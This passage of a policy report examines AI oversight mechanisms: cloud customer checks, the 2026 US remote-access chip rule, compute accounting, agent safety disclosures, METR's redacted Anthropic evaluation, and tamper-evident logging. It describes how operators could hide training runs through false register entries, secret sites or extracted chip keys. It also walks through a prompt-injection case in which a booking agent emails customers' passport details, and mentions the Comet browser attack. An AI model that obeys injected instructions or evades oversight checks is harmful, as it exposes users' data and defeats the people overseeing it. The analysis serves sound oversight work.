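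This would make the provider a gatekeeper, but one with little information about a reseller's customers. Chrome can immediately detect a certificate that lacks timestamps, whereas a provider that receives no report from a reseller cannot tell whether the reseller had no large training runs or failed to report one. The provider sees a single account in the reseller's name, and the chip-hours on it might belong to one big customer or fifty small ones. The Bureau of Industry and Security recognised part of the problem, warning that foreign resellers "might not track identity" and that this already hindered investigations.

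A provider would have to report only transactions it had "knowledge" of. Knowledge would include awareness that such a transaction was highly probable, which the department could infer if a company deliberately avoided the facts. But a provider that genuinely could not identify the customers behind a reseller would have nothing to report. Foreign subsidiaries of American providers would not count as American providers, because companies had argued that including them would exceed the president's original order on customer checks.

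The proposal included some protection against front companies. Providers would have to identify anyone who owned at least 25% of a customer or had substantial control over it. Even so, some commenters on an earlier outline expected malicious customers to be clever enough to evade identity checks.

AGORA's *AI Cloud KYC Proposed Rule (Department of Commerce)*, an entry in a database of AI policies, lists the proposal as not enacted, based on a copy from March 2025. The end of Executive Order 14110, issued in 2023, removed the president's instruction to require reports on training runs. The proposal's customer checks rest on a separate order from January 2021. Ansari writes that the 2023 order showed that cloud provider reporting was feasible in practice. That claim is too strong, because providers never had to report their foreign customers' training runs under this proposal.

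### The export rule of November 2026

The United States has since taken a different approach to foreign customers. Its export controls restrict which countries and companies can obtain advanced chips, but they did not stop data centres elsewhere from renting out the same chips over the internet. According to Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026), the Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009 that the controls did not cover providing computing power remotely.

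The Bureau of Industry and Security's rule *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. A company needs a licence to export or transfer advanced chips if it knows they will go to a data centre that supplies significant computing power to companies whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in China, Macau or another country under a US arms embargo. The rule also covers indirect access, such as through a reseller. Data centres, foreign chip factories and exporters must investigate their customers, including who owns or controls them.

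Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) gives the threshold as 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure that combines a chip's speed with the precision of its calculations. That is about 760 Nvidia H100 chips. At 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second each, they would perform roughly 10²⁵ operations in a year, close to the EU's threshold for a single model.

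The rule counts linked data centres together. It also applies if a data centre takes on such customers after receiving its chips. Data centres that already served them have 90 days from the effective date, until 17 February 2027, to get a licence if they want to continue. A customer might still stay below the threshold by renting smaller amounts from unconnected data centres. Because the licence requirement again depends on what the data centre knows, a reseller could get around it by lying about its customers if the data centre's checks were reasonable.

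The rule does not create a reporting system for training runs. A French or American developer can train a model of any size without having to report it under the rule, while a Chinese company may need a licence to use the chips even if it does not train a model. The main exemption is for commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose posts for a social media feed.

Exporters also need licences to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the Bureau sees a higher risk of diversion. Companies with American headquarters or parents are exempt if the exporter meets certain reporting requirements. The Bureau's summary of the rule does not mention a requirement for chips to confirm their location.

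Miller Chevalier's *BIS Export Controls 2025 Year Review and 2026 Mid Year Update* (2026) describes a January 2025 rule that had already extended customer checks to the start of the supply chain, with new vetting and reporting requirements for companies that make and package chips. Policy has changed repeatedly since then. In January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) changed the policy for reviewing licence applications. In March, the Commerce Department withdrew a draft rule that would have required American approval for AI chip exports to any country, as Bloomberg Government reported in *US Withdraws Draft Rule That Called for Global AI Chip Permits* (2026). The November rule may change too, since the Bureau is accepting comments until 19 January 2027.

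### Accounting for every chip-hour

Inspectors could test a developer's figures by working out what all its chips did. Scher and Thiergart (2024) call this compute accounting in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. A data centre keeps a register of its chips' work, which inspectors check. The operator then tries to show that the unexplained chip-hours are too few for a large undeclared training run.

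Suppose a company has 100,000 chips, each performing 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations per second, and can account for 95% of their time over a year. The other 5% is equivalent to 5,000 chips running all year, or about 3.15 × 10⁷ seconds. The unexplained computing is therefore

5,000 × (4 × 10¹⁴) × (3.15 × 10⁷) ≈ 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP.

That would be enough to train a model well above the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, but not enough to reach California's threshold of 10²⁶. To rule out a hidden run at the EU threshold, the company would have to account for all but about 0.8% of its chip-hours. For California's threshold, it could leave nearly 8% unexplained. With a million chips, both margins would be a tenth as large. As companies buy more chips, their accounting has to become more precise unless the thresholds also rise.

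Chips break down, undergo repairs and wait for work, so unexplained time does not prove that anyone broke a rule. Power readings can help because an idle chip uses much less electricity than a busy one. False entries are harder to deal with. If the company exaggerates the size of its genuine jobs and uses the extra 5% of chip-hours for a secret one, the register still balances and the same 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP stays hidden.

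Inspectors could look for exaggerated entries by re-running part of a declared job. They would need the developer's code and data, which the developer will not want a rival to see. Scher and Thiergart suggest using a data centre that both sides trust, but concede that this is a lot to ask. Inspectors would also need a good estimate of how efficiently the job could have run. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists making this estimate as an open research problem, along with detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run.

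Software can also identify training jobs from their power use, network traffic and similar signs. Ansari cites classifiers that reached 95% accuracy across ten types of model. But nobody has systematically tested them against operators who disguise their work, which is the case that matters most here.

### Looking for computers that nobody declared

Compute accounting covers only the chips that inspectors know about, so an operator with a secret data centre can present a perfect register for all its other sites. Baker and colleagues therefore separate checking declared work from finding undeclared work, which may take place in known or hidden data centres. They propose six largely independent layers of checks for activities that use thousands of chips for several months.

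Three of the layers use equipment. Security features built into chips could record traces of what the chips do, network taps could intercept data passing between them, and sensors could measure things like power use. Taps and sensors need access to the data centre, so they don't work at a site the operator hides. Built-in features require less from operators because the chip maker handles much of the work, just as certificate authorities embed timestamps for website owners. But older chips without secure features would not be covered and might need replacing.

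The other three layers depend on people and are better suited to finding holdouts. A whistleblower can reveal a secret site without its operator's consent. If 200 people know about the site and each independently has a 1% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one reports it is about 87%. If only 20 people know, the chance is about 18%. A government could lower these odds by choosing loyal staff and punishing anyone who talks, so Baker and colleagues are right to call the effectiveness of whistleblower programmes unclear.

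Staff interviews may expose contradictions, but inspectors have to know whom to interview and get access to them. Intelligence agencies can work without the operator's cooperation, and often without another government's. But their findings are harder for other countries to verify, and spying can damage the trust that an agreement needs. Satellite images and public information can add evidence, but Baker and colleagues consider them less robust than the six main layers.

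An agreement could also discourage open refusal. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could presume a violation when a party will not cooperate, as in nuclear non-proliferation. Inspectors would still need a tip or other evidence to find a holdout they did not know about.

Scher and Thiergart recommend tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, partly because so few companies make advanced chips. Inspectors could count the chips in each declared data centre and install cameras to check that they stay there. This needs no new technology, but the operator has to let the inspectors in, and the method misses any chips diverted before the first count.

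A chip could also help confirm its own location. A trusted server sends the chip a challenge, the chip returns a signed reply, and the server measures how long the exchange takes. Because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within ten milliseconds means the chip is at most 1,500 kilometres away. Ansari cites an estimate that a network of several dozen such servers would cost less than $1 million to set up and maintain over several years. The test fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and uses it to answer from another place.

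### Which methods are ready

Ansari rates 20 hardware-related methods by how soon they could be available. The table gives examples from each category.

| Ansari's rating | Examples |
|---|---|
| Usable now | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, physical inspections, export controls |
| Needs engineering but no basic research | Customer identity checks, chip registries, location checks by software |
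| Needs research and development | Secure meters inside chips, cryptographic proof of how a developer trained a model |
| Speculative | Training runs that cannot start until several parties approve |

A method with a high rating may still fail to catch a determined cheat. Billing records are usable now but do not cover a developer's own machines, and power readings alone cannot distinguish AI training from a climate simulation. The H100 already has counters that record its operations, but its designers intended them for finding faults, and an owner may be able to tamper with them.

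Secure meters could count operations even on machines that no cloud provider sees. Ansari cites an estimate that developing them would take 18 months to four years and that getting enough of the new chips into use would take another four, so the whole programme would take five and a half to eight years from today. Baker and colleagues expect that the hardware-based layers could still be circumvented until researchers make substantial progress, while some measures that rely on people could start much sooner.

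Stronger monitoring could also expose trade secrets, and a government that could switch off chips remotely would have great power over the countries that import them. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action. They would also limit checks to very large users, which would spare universities and small companies. However, Rahman found through modelling that developers could weaken reporting thresholds by spreading training over many small sites.

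## Reporting of safety evaluations

A developer whose training run exceeds a legal computing threshold usually has to assess the model for serious risks and report the results. But most people use models through products in which other companies have added tools, instructions or further training, and the developer's tests may not cover these additions.

### A booking agent and its base model

Suppose a developer tests a new language model in a chat window. Testers paste in web pages that contain hidden instructions, an attack called prompt injection, and the model follows the instructions 2% of the time. When it does, it usually gives a strange answer. A second company then connects the model to a web browser and an email account, trains it further on records of past bookings, and sells it as a booking agent. A travel agency buys the agent and gives it access to customers' passport details.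 An instruction hidden on a hotel's website could now make the agent email those details to a stranger.

The travel agency can learn little from the 2% figure, even if it is accurate. The extra training may have changed how often the model obeys hidden instructions, and the developer never tested what happens when the model can send email. Staufer, Feng and colleagues argue in *The 2025 AI Agent Index* that safety-critical behaviour comes from an agent's planning, tools, memory and policies as well as the model's abilities. They warn that buyers and regulators who see only the model's documents may be falsely reassured.

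A useful finding can also fail to reach everyone in the chain who needs it. If the developer warns the booking company about hidden instructions, but the booking company tells the travel agency only that its agent runs on a safety-tested model, the agency has no reason to restrict the agent's email access. Failures have to be reported back up the chain too. If the agency discovers a leak and switches the agent off without telling anyone, neither the developer nor the booking company's other customers will learn about the leak.

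In 2025, security researchers found that malicious text on a web page could make Comet, a browser agent from Perplexity, carry out commands. Staufer and colleagues found research by Perplexity on defending against such attacks, but no published safety evaluation of Comet itself.

OpenAI makes both ChatGPT Agent and the model inside it, and can see how people use the agent. Control over a product is often more divided. HubSpot's Breeze agents run on OpenAI's models, but HubSpot's business customers configure them. HubSpot cannot foresee every way customers will use the agents, and the customers have no way to inspect the model. HubSpot reported that a security firm had tried to break into Breeze, but Staufer and colleagues found no published method or results.

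### What the makers of 30 agents publish

For each of the Index's 30 agents, the researchers checked whether developers had published eight kinds of safety information by the end of 2025: guardrails, isolation from other systems, risk evaluations, safety evaluations, outside testing, benchmark results, rewards for reporting security flaws, and known incidents. They counted only information about the agent itself, not safety reports on the underlying model.

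| Type of agent | Number of agents | Safety items with no public information |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 12 | 42 of 96 (44%) |
| Browser | 5 | 24 of 40 (60%) |
| Business workflow | 13 | 69 of 104 (66%) |
| All | 30 | 135 of 240 (56%) |

Anthropic's Claude Code was the only agent with information on all eight items. The agents from Moonshot AI and Manus had information on one each. Developers of 25 of the 30 agents published no internal safety results, and the researchers found nothing about outside testing for 23 of the agents.

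Only ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI Codex, Claude Code and Gemini 2.5 Computer Use had their own system cards, documents that describe a system's abilities, risks and test results. According to AI Agent Index's *Further Details*, these were also the only four of the 13 most autonomous agents whose developers disclosed safety evaluations of the agent itself.

All four agent-specific system cards come from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google, which train their own models. No company that built its agent on another company's model had published one. Divided control may not be the only reason, since these three companies also have more money and safety staff than most. But the pattern fits Staufer's complaint, in the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*, that many developers report on the language model's safety but publish little about the agent that runs on it.

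The scores measure only what companies published about safety. The researchers did not test the agents, and a company may have run thorough tests without publishing the results. A company can also complete an item with a brief statement, even when the item deserves a long report. The researchers gave companies four weeks to correct the entries, but companies made substantive comments on only four of the 30.

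### Whether three model families make the gap easier to close

Outside China, nearly all the agents in the Index depend on OpenAI's GPT, Anthropic's Claude or Google's Gemini. Staufer and colleagues see a possible advantage in this, because evaluators can concentrate on a handful of models. A weakness found in one may apply to many products. Certificate Transparency benefited from a similar concentration, since a few hundred certificate authorities did the work for millions of websites.

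The comparison works less well for agents. A certificate authority can embed timestamps that work on any customer's website, but a model developer cannot test every set of tools that customers might add. If 20 companies build different agents on three models, a regulator needs three model reports and 20 product reports. Concentration among model developers reduces only the number of model reports, which are the ones most likely to exist already.

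OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could refuse to supply models to companies that do not publish tests of their agents. They have little commercial reason to do so, because a refused customer could move to a rival. Nine of the 30 agents already let users choose among models from different providers. The three companies also sell their own agents, so other developers might reasonably hesitate to send them detailed test results.

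Agents that share a model also share its weaknesses, and Staufer warned that a decline in one model's safety could spread to hundreds of agents. A builder's tests can therefore become outdated when its supplier updates the model, even if the builder changes nothing. Concentration would help most if model developers tested common combinations, such as a model with a browser and an email account, and gave builders the same tests to repeat after each change.

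### What California, New York and the EU require

The Index describes the situation on 31 December 2025, one day before California's SB 53 took effect. New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025. Later amendments brought it closer to California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. The EU's rules for general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models on the EU market before the rules began have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

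| Law | Who has the fullest duties | What the public receives | What officials receive |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developers above 10²⁶ FLOP with annual revenue over $500 million | A safety framework, and a summary of risk assessments for each new frontier model | Incident reports, normally within 15 days, and summaries of risks from internal use |
| New York's RAISE Act | Large developers, defined much as in California | Similar documents | Incident reports within 72 hours |
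| EU AI Act | Providers of models with systemic risk, presumed above 10²⁵ FLOP | A summary of training data, but no general right to see safety results | Evaluation records on request, and reports of serious incidents |

SB 53 requires large developers to state how much they used outside evaluators. They can redact published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security. But they must keep the unredacted version for five years and, as far as those concerns allow, describe what kind of information they removed and why, so readers can at least tell that something is missing.

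The American laws focus on catastrophic risks, such as help with making biological weapons. A leak of passport details from one travel agency would normally fall far below that level. The laws also apply only to companies that train very large models, so the booking company would have no duty to report. Even full compliance with SB 53 would therefore leave most of the gaps in the Index.

The EU's AI Act deals more directly with how information passes between companies. A model's provider must give companies that build on the model enough information to understand its abilities and limits, so the booking company should learn about the model's known weaknesses. But these rules for general-purpose models do not require the booking company to test its finished agent or to tell the travel agency about those weaknesses. Other parts of the Act may require this if the product has a high-risk use,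 such as screening job applicants.

### Who signed the EU's Code of Practice

Providers can use the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice to show that they comply with the EU's rules. It is separate from the Code on marking AI content. Its safety and security chapter applies only to providers of models with systemic risk. They agree to send the EU's AI Office a report on each such model, including evaluation results, and normally to involve independent evaluators. They publish a summary only if it is needed to assess or reduce systemic risk.

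| Position in August 2025 | Developers |
|---|---|
| Signed the full Code | Amazon, Anthropic, Google, IBM, Microsoft, Mistral, OpenAI |
| Signed only the safety and security chapter | xAI |
| Declined | Meta |

DeepSeek and Alibaba were not on the list of signatories either. Meta objected that the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act. A company that does not sign must still obey the Act and show its compliance in some other way. The number of signatories is therefore a poor measure of how many developers have legal duties.

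xAI's choice matters for the chain because the transparency chapter covers the documents that a provider gives to companies building on its model. By signing only the safety chapter, xAI promised to report to regulators under the Code but made no matching promise about informing its customers. The Act still requires xAI to inform them.

### Open-weight models and smaller companies

The EU exempts providers of free and open-source models from some duties, including preparing documents for regulators and for companies that build on the model, unless the model poses systemic risk. SB 53 has no special exemption for open-weight models. Under either law, the developer can test only the version it releases. Someone who downloads the model can train it to ignore its safety rules, and the developer may never find out.

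Companies that modify a model rarely become responsible for reporting on it. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a company generally counts as the provider of a modified model only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, far more than fine-tuning usually needs. This spares thousands of small firms from heavy paperwork, but a small amount of training can still change how a model behaves.

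California also limits the burden on smaller developers. A developer above the computing threshold but below $500 million in revenue has to publish basic facts about each new frontier model and report critical incidents, but does not have to publish a safety framework or summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk. The revenue cutoff is easy to apply, but a model's danger does not depend on its developer's revenue.

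### METR's report on Anthropic

An outside evaluation can also lose much of its evidence before it reaches the public. In October 2026, *An update on independent evaluators* announced that Anthropic had begun giving a team from the evaluator METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic had also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

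METR investigated how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own research. According to a passage from METR's report quoted in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026), Anthropic gave METR data on training and computing, the scores of unreleased models, forecasts, and interviews with staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025 (plausible range roughly 1.3 to 3 times). It attributed most of the increase to the use of AI in research, though with much uncertainty.

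Anthropic let METR publish these broad conclusions but, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), redacted a majority of the evidence that METR found most informative. Anthropic's stated aim was to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". Mowshowitz notes that the missing material includes the analysis of bottlenecks that might slow further progress.

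The redactions matter more because METR found that much of the hidden evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on questions where well-informed researchers might disagree. METR kept the right to disclose that Anthropic had made redactions and whether METR's findings depended on them. It also published a table showing which important evidence it could and could not discuss.

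A second document shows how a public summary can lose uncertainty. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the private version put the central estimate just below two and said the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated that one of Anthropic's indicators implied a factor of 1.97. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risks from its July models were low, but considers it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Readers of the public version would have had much less reason to suspect this.

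Evidence can be missing from a safety report for reasons other than redaction. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, on Anthropic's February 2026 risk report, found no specific redactions that Anthropic had asked METR to comment on. But the risk report relied substantially on internal tests, monitoring and a staff survey that Anthropic had only summarised.

Outside evaluations also vary in independence. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, it relied mainly on information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks, answers to a questionnaire and one interview. METR ran a few tests of its own over ten business days. Anthropic could then review and edit METR's summary, although METR approved the final text. In a survey that recorded only "third-party testing: yes", this assessment and the much deeper October investigation would have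 the same entry.

### Secrecy, cost and comparison

Anthropic has a good reason to keep some details from the public. If METR had published the methods that made research faster, rivals could have copied them, which would have added to the acceleration METR was measuring. Anthropic also points out that some safety information could help malicious users. For example, a detailed account of how to defeat a model's safeguards would be dangerous until the developer had fixed the weaknesses.

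These reasons are weaker when the reader is an official who can keep a secret. In November, Liam Byrne, chair of the British House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on 4 December. In the reply, White (2026), who heads the company's UK and Ireland business, accepted that the redactions make METR's work hard for others to verify and called this a trade-off that Anthropic continues to assess.

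Byrne (2026) replied the same day that the reasons for not publishing the information did not rule out sharing it confidentially, and asked for a copy by 11 December. The distinction is fair, since Anthropic had already trusted METR with the material. Anthropic could reasonably ask how the committee would prevent leaks, but White did not raise that concern in the letter.

Confidential access would still leave other scientists and developers uninformed. Cotra (2026) argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that companies learn about one another's safety methods mainly from what they publish, because private exchanges between competitors are legally and socially difficult. Published evidence also lets outsiders judge whether an evaluator did good work or was too friendly to the company. Cotra, who works at METR but was expressing a personal view, accepts that trade secrets and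 limited staff make complete openness impossible.

Published scores can mislead when developers don't describe their test methods. Suppose two developers test the same model against hidden instructions, which succeed in 2% of attempts. One developer allows a single attempt per test and reports a 2% failure rate. The other allows ten attempts and counts a failure if any of them succeeds. If the attempts are independent, the second developer reports a failure rate of about 18%, nine times the first developer's rate for the same model.

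Thorough testing is also slow. A team that spent ten working days on each of the Index's 30 agents would need 300 working days to test them all once, and many of the agents would have changed before it finished. A small company may be unable to pay for outside tests after every update. It could more easily afford to repeat a short standard test and run deeper checks only on agents that handle money or sensitive data.

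Much of the information needed for comparison is not secret and costs little to publish. A developer can state which version it tested, which tools the agent had, how many attempts the testers made and what counted as a failure without revealing how it trained the model. If the booking company did the same for its agent, the travel agency would know whether anyone had tested that agent with access to email.

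## Designs that still work when some parties hold out

Many of the failures described so far happen in the middle of a chain, as when a social platform drops a picture's credentials. Early computer networks had a similar problem. Saltzer, Reed and Clark (1984) argued in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* that if a function has to be reliable, the programs at the two ends must complete it themselves, because nothing between them can guarantee the result. An oversight system built this way needs fewer parties to cooperate. Other designs allow for missing records by using different evidence to fill the gaps.

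### Checking at the ends

When a program copies a file from computer A to computer B, a disk fault, a software mistake, a lost packet or a crash could damage the copy. Saltzer and colleagues recommend a check at the end rather than trying to protect every step. Computer B reads the finished copy from its own disk, calculates a checksum (a short number that depends on the whole file) and sends it to A. If the checksum doesn't match the original's, A sends the file again.

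A network at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology lacked this check. Programmers assumed that transfers were reliable because the network verified each packet's checksum between gateways, but nothing protected the data inside a gateway. One faulty gateway swapped a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes, and over time it corrupted some of an operating system's source files. The owners had to compare the files with old listings by hand.

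Reliable steps in the middle still save effort. If a network loses one message in a hundred, a 500-message file arrives complete less than 1% of the time, so the network should repair most losses along the way. The final check catches the rest, so the steps in the middle don't have to be perfect.

The same approach would have helped with the pump order, in which a factory's request for two pumps reached the supplier as an order for 200. Before shipping, the supplier could have asked the factory directly to confirm the quantity and price. The factory would have noticed the mistake even if the purchasing firm and the maker of the ordering tool kept no logs. Such checks would delay each order slightly, and the supplier would need to get the factory's contact address from an independent source, since a dishonest purchasing firm could supply its own. Phone carriers that send signatures by a separate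 route also bypass the party that holds out, though both carriers have to support the method.

An end-to-end check still depends on both ends taking part, so a viewer has nothing to check if a generator never marks its pictures. Saltzer and colleagues, quoted in Witchel's teaching notes (2025), call their argument a guideline and advise care in identifying the end points. Moors's *A critical review of "End-to-end arguments in system design"* adds that trust should help decide whether to place a function at the ends or along the route. The factory and the supplier in the pump order both want the quantity to be right, but a forger and a viewer have no such common interest.

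### Overlapping records

If a signal needs three parties and each independently takes part 60% of the time, coverage is 0.6³, or about 22%. If each party instead has a 60% chance of keeping its own record, and any one record is enough, coverage is 1 − 0.4³, or about 94%. For n parties that each independently keep a record with probability p, coverage is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

| What the checker needs | Coverage if the parties miss items independently | Coverage if all three miss the same items |
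|---|---|---|
| All three records | 22% | 60% |
| At least two records | 65% | 60% |
| At least one record | 94% | 60% |

The records should have different weaknesses, as the last column shows. Three agent logs that depend on the same trace identifier become hard to join once one company drops the identifier. A developer's own figure for a training run, a cloud provider's bill and a power reading are less likely to all fail at once, so compute accounting compares several kinds of evidence.

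Accepting any single record also makes the checker easier to fool, because one forged record is enough. Requiring two records that agree gives some protection but lowers coverage from 94% to 65%. A platform deciding whether to add a label might accept one record, while a court deciding who should pay for 200 pumps would want more.

### Looking up a lost content credential

Content credentials can use overlapping records too. C2PA has specified a way to recover a manifest, the signed record inside a file, after someone has stripped it out. A copy stays in an online repository, where a checker can find it using either a watermark hidden in the picture or a fingerprint, a compact description that software calculates from the picture.

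Adobe offers a service of this kind. According to *CAI Soft binding resolution API*, software extracts an identifier from a watermark called TrustMark and uses it to retrieve the manifest. If the maker of the AI picture of a flooded city had used such a service, the picture could still be linked to its history after a platform deleted the metadata.

If the metadata survives on 30% of pictures and the lookup works for 80% of the rest, coverage rises from 30% to 86%. The platform no longer has to cooperate, but the repository has to stay online and someone has to make the lookup. The generator also still has to add the watermark and store the manifest, and if it does nothing, both methods fail.

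The lookup also depends on how well the watermark survives editing. In *SynthID-Image*, Google's researchers applied 30 common changes, such as compression and geometric distortion, to watermarked pictures. They set the detectors to raise false alarms on about 0.1% of unmarked pictures under the harshest versions of these changes. When pictures were changed by random amounts, the detectors found Google's watermark in 99.98% of them, compared with about 66% and 79% for two versions of TrustMark. Google was comparing its own product with competitors, so an independent test would be more convincing. A lookup is also harder than detection, because the software has to recover the right identifier, not just detect a watermark.

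Fingerprints add nothing to the picture, so they work on pictures without a watermark, as long as someone stored the fingerprint. Their main weakness is false matches, which become more common as the database grows. If an unrelated picture has a one-in-a-billion chance of matching any given entry, a database of a million entries would produce a false match for about one picture in a thousand. A database of ten billion, roughly the number of images and video frames that Google had watermarked by 2025, would produce ten false matches per picture on average. Storage costs grow too, so Google's researchers suggest keeping fingerprints only for a limited time. To guard against forgery, they also propose accepting a picture only if it has the right watermark and matches a stored fingerprint.

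If nobody can recover the manifest, a later party can start a new one. C2PA (2025) notes that viewers can then base their trust on whoever signed the newest credential. For example, a news agency could investigate an unsigned photograph, conclude that it is genuine and sign it. Readers would know that the agency vouches for the photograph, although the photograph's earlier history would still be missing.

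Recovery creates a privacy risk, because a watermark could lead strangers to a photographer who removed the metadata for safety. The repository's operator may also learn which pictures people are checking. For AI images, storing no personal details in the repository would avoid much of the risk of exposing someone's identity.

### Records kept by both sides

Some transactions leave a record with each party, such as when an employer and an employee both report the same wages. If two companies each independently keep a usable record of 60% of their dealings with each other, at least one record exists for 84% of the dealings and both exist for 36%. An investigator can show that a deal took place with one record, but needs both to find a contradiction between the companies' accounts.

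*Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system that links such records between companies. When one company's agent passes a task to another's, the second company's log stores the first agent's identity, a hash of its request and the limits of its authority. The first company should also sign a token stating those limits. For the pump order, the token might allow a purchase of up to $800. If the purchasing firm later claimed that the factory had asked for 200 pumps, the factory could produce its original request, and the hash in the firm's own log would match it.

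The system also protects each company's log from later changes. It links every entry to the one before it, groups the entries into batches and calculates a hash M for each batch with a Merkle tree, the structure that Certificate Transparency uses. It then combines that hash with the previous batch's result:

Rₜ = H(Mₜ ‖ Rₜ₋₁).

H is a hash function, and ‖ joins two values end to end. The company publishes the 32-byte value Rₜ on a public blockchain. If the company later changes or removes a log entry, its log no longer matches the published value.

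An auditor can combine signed log sections from several companies even if one company refuses to provide its own. Suppose the factory's log shows that it asked the purchasing firm for two pumps, and the ordering tool's log shows that the purchasing firm requested 200. The change must have happened inside the purchasing firm, and the auditor can establish this without the firm's records. To match the two entries, the auditor needs a common identifier, such as a shared order number, so contracts should require an identifier that does not depend on the firm's internal system.

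Publishing the hashes for 100,000 events in batches of 100 cost about $2.30. Recording an event added a median of 48 microseconds and took 512 bytes of storage. In tests, the system detected every attempt to edit, delete or reorder entries, or to show different histories to different people, and raised no false alarms. But the tests used synthetic workloads and the records of coding agents, so they don't show how the system would perform in a dispute between real companies. The $2.30 also excludes the work of fitting the recorder into each company's software.

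Bindschaedler and colleagues state that the system does not try to guarantee complete logs. A company can leave an action out, and an intruder who controls its computers can write false new entries. The blockchain is unnecessary if the companies have already agreed on a neutral auditor or timestamping service.

To protect privacy, the system encrypts each event with its own key, so an auditor who needs three events out of a thousand receives only three keys. However, a court that obtained the key for a whole batch could read everything in it. The log also leaves the tool's name and the time of each action unencrypted, which could reveal a good deal about a company's business.

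Joint audits are most practical where companies have already accepted common rules. Reid and colleagues distinguish systems that one organisation controls, shared environments with agreed rules, and open environments without a central authority. A purchasing marketplace is a shared environment and could require its members to keep linked logs. Nobody can impose that requirement on every agent on the open internet.

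### When only the text survives

Sometimes an investigator has no logs, only a report or email that several agents wrote together. *When Only the Final Text Survives* (Nian, Cao and colleagues, 2026) tests a watermark for this case. Each agent has its own secret key, which slightly changes its choice of words. An auditor who holds all the keys can estimate where one agent's text ends and another's begins. With four to six agents, the method assigned 82% to 87% of tokens to the right agent.

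Finding the agent that caused a failure was much harder. Human annotators had identified the agent responsible in transcripts of failed tasks. The researchers removed the agents' names from these transcripts, then used three methods to search them for the responsible agent. The table shows how often each method identified the right agent.

| Search method | Names intact | Names removed, no watermark | Names removed, watermark |
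|---|---|---|---|
| Whole transcript at once | 54.3% | 4.2% | 24.5% |
| Step by step | 35.2% | 0% | 21.5% |
| Binary search | 44.1% | 0% | 22.0% |

*Auditable Agents*, by Nian and colleagues, presents these results as evidence that investigators can recover some information about responsibility without ordinary logs. That is fair, but the near-zero figures make the improvement look larger than it is. Without names or watermarks, the analysis had almost no way to name any agent. An investigator who knew which agents took part could guess at random and, with four agents, be right 25% of the time.

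An accuracy of 21.5% to 24.5% might help an investigator decide where to look first, but it is far too low to justify blaming a company. Even with names intact, the best method was right only about half the time. With the watermark, the three methods found the exact step that caused the failure in 4% to 15% of cases.

The watermark also cannot show whether an agent had permission to act, or restore an entry that someone deleted. A change from 2 to 200 in an order form is too short to carry a useful pattern. Heavy rewriting weakens the signal, and the method was not designed to prevent removal or forgery. Every agent must use the watermark from the start, so it helps when logs disappear but not when a company never took part.

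### Test items that find the weak link

A chain's operators can find many losses by sending known items through it and checking what arrives. The Washington Post and Indicator did this by posting marked AI content on social platforms. Their tests were occasional, but a standards body or regulator could run similar ones every week, with different file types, devices and upload routes.

A tester can find where a signal disappears by checking for it after each step. For the flooded-city picture, the tester would look for the manifest after the editing program exports the file, after the news site resizes it and after a platform republishes it. For agents, a tester could place a small order, cancel it and ask each company for the matching log entry. A company that cannot produce the entry can then fix the problem before a real dispute.

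Rarer faults take more tests to find. If a platform loses the credentials on 10% of uploads at random, 30 test uploads have about a 96% chance of revealing at least one loss. If it loses them on 1%, the tester needs about 300 uploads for a 95% chance. The faulty gateway at MIT would have been harder to catch, because a 10,000-byte test file would have passed undamaged about 99% of the time. It would have taken three million bytes of test data to have a 95% chance of exposing the fault.

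These tests cost little to run and need little help from the companies involved, but they mostly detect accidental losses, because a dishonest company could recognise the test accounts and treat them well. They also give little information about people who avoid the tested route, just as an estimate of how much text carries a watermark gives little information about unmarked AI writing.

### Starting with few adopters

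Most of these designs still need some parties to adopt first, but as Thaler noted, each party has a reason to wait for the others. *Bootstrapping the Adoption of Internet Security Protocols* (Ozment and Schechter, 2006) models this problem by assuming that a user adopts a security technology only when its benefit exceeds its cost, and that the benefit grows as others join.

In one version of their model, a user's benefit when a fraction x of all users has adopted is

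B(x) = ln(1 + (eᴹ − 1)x),

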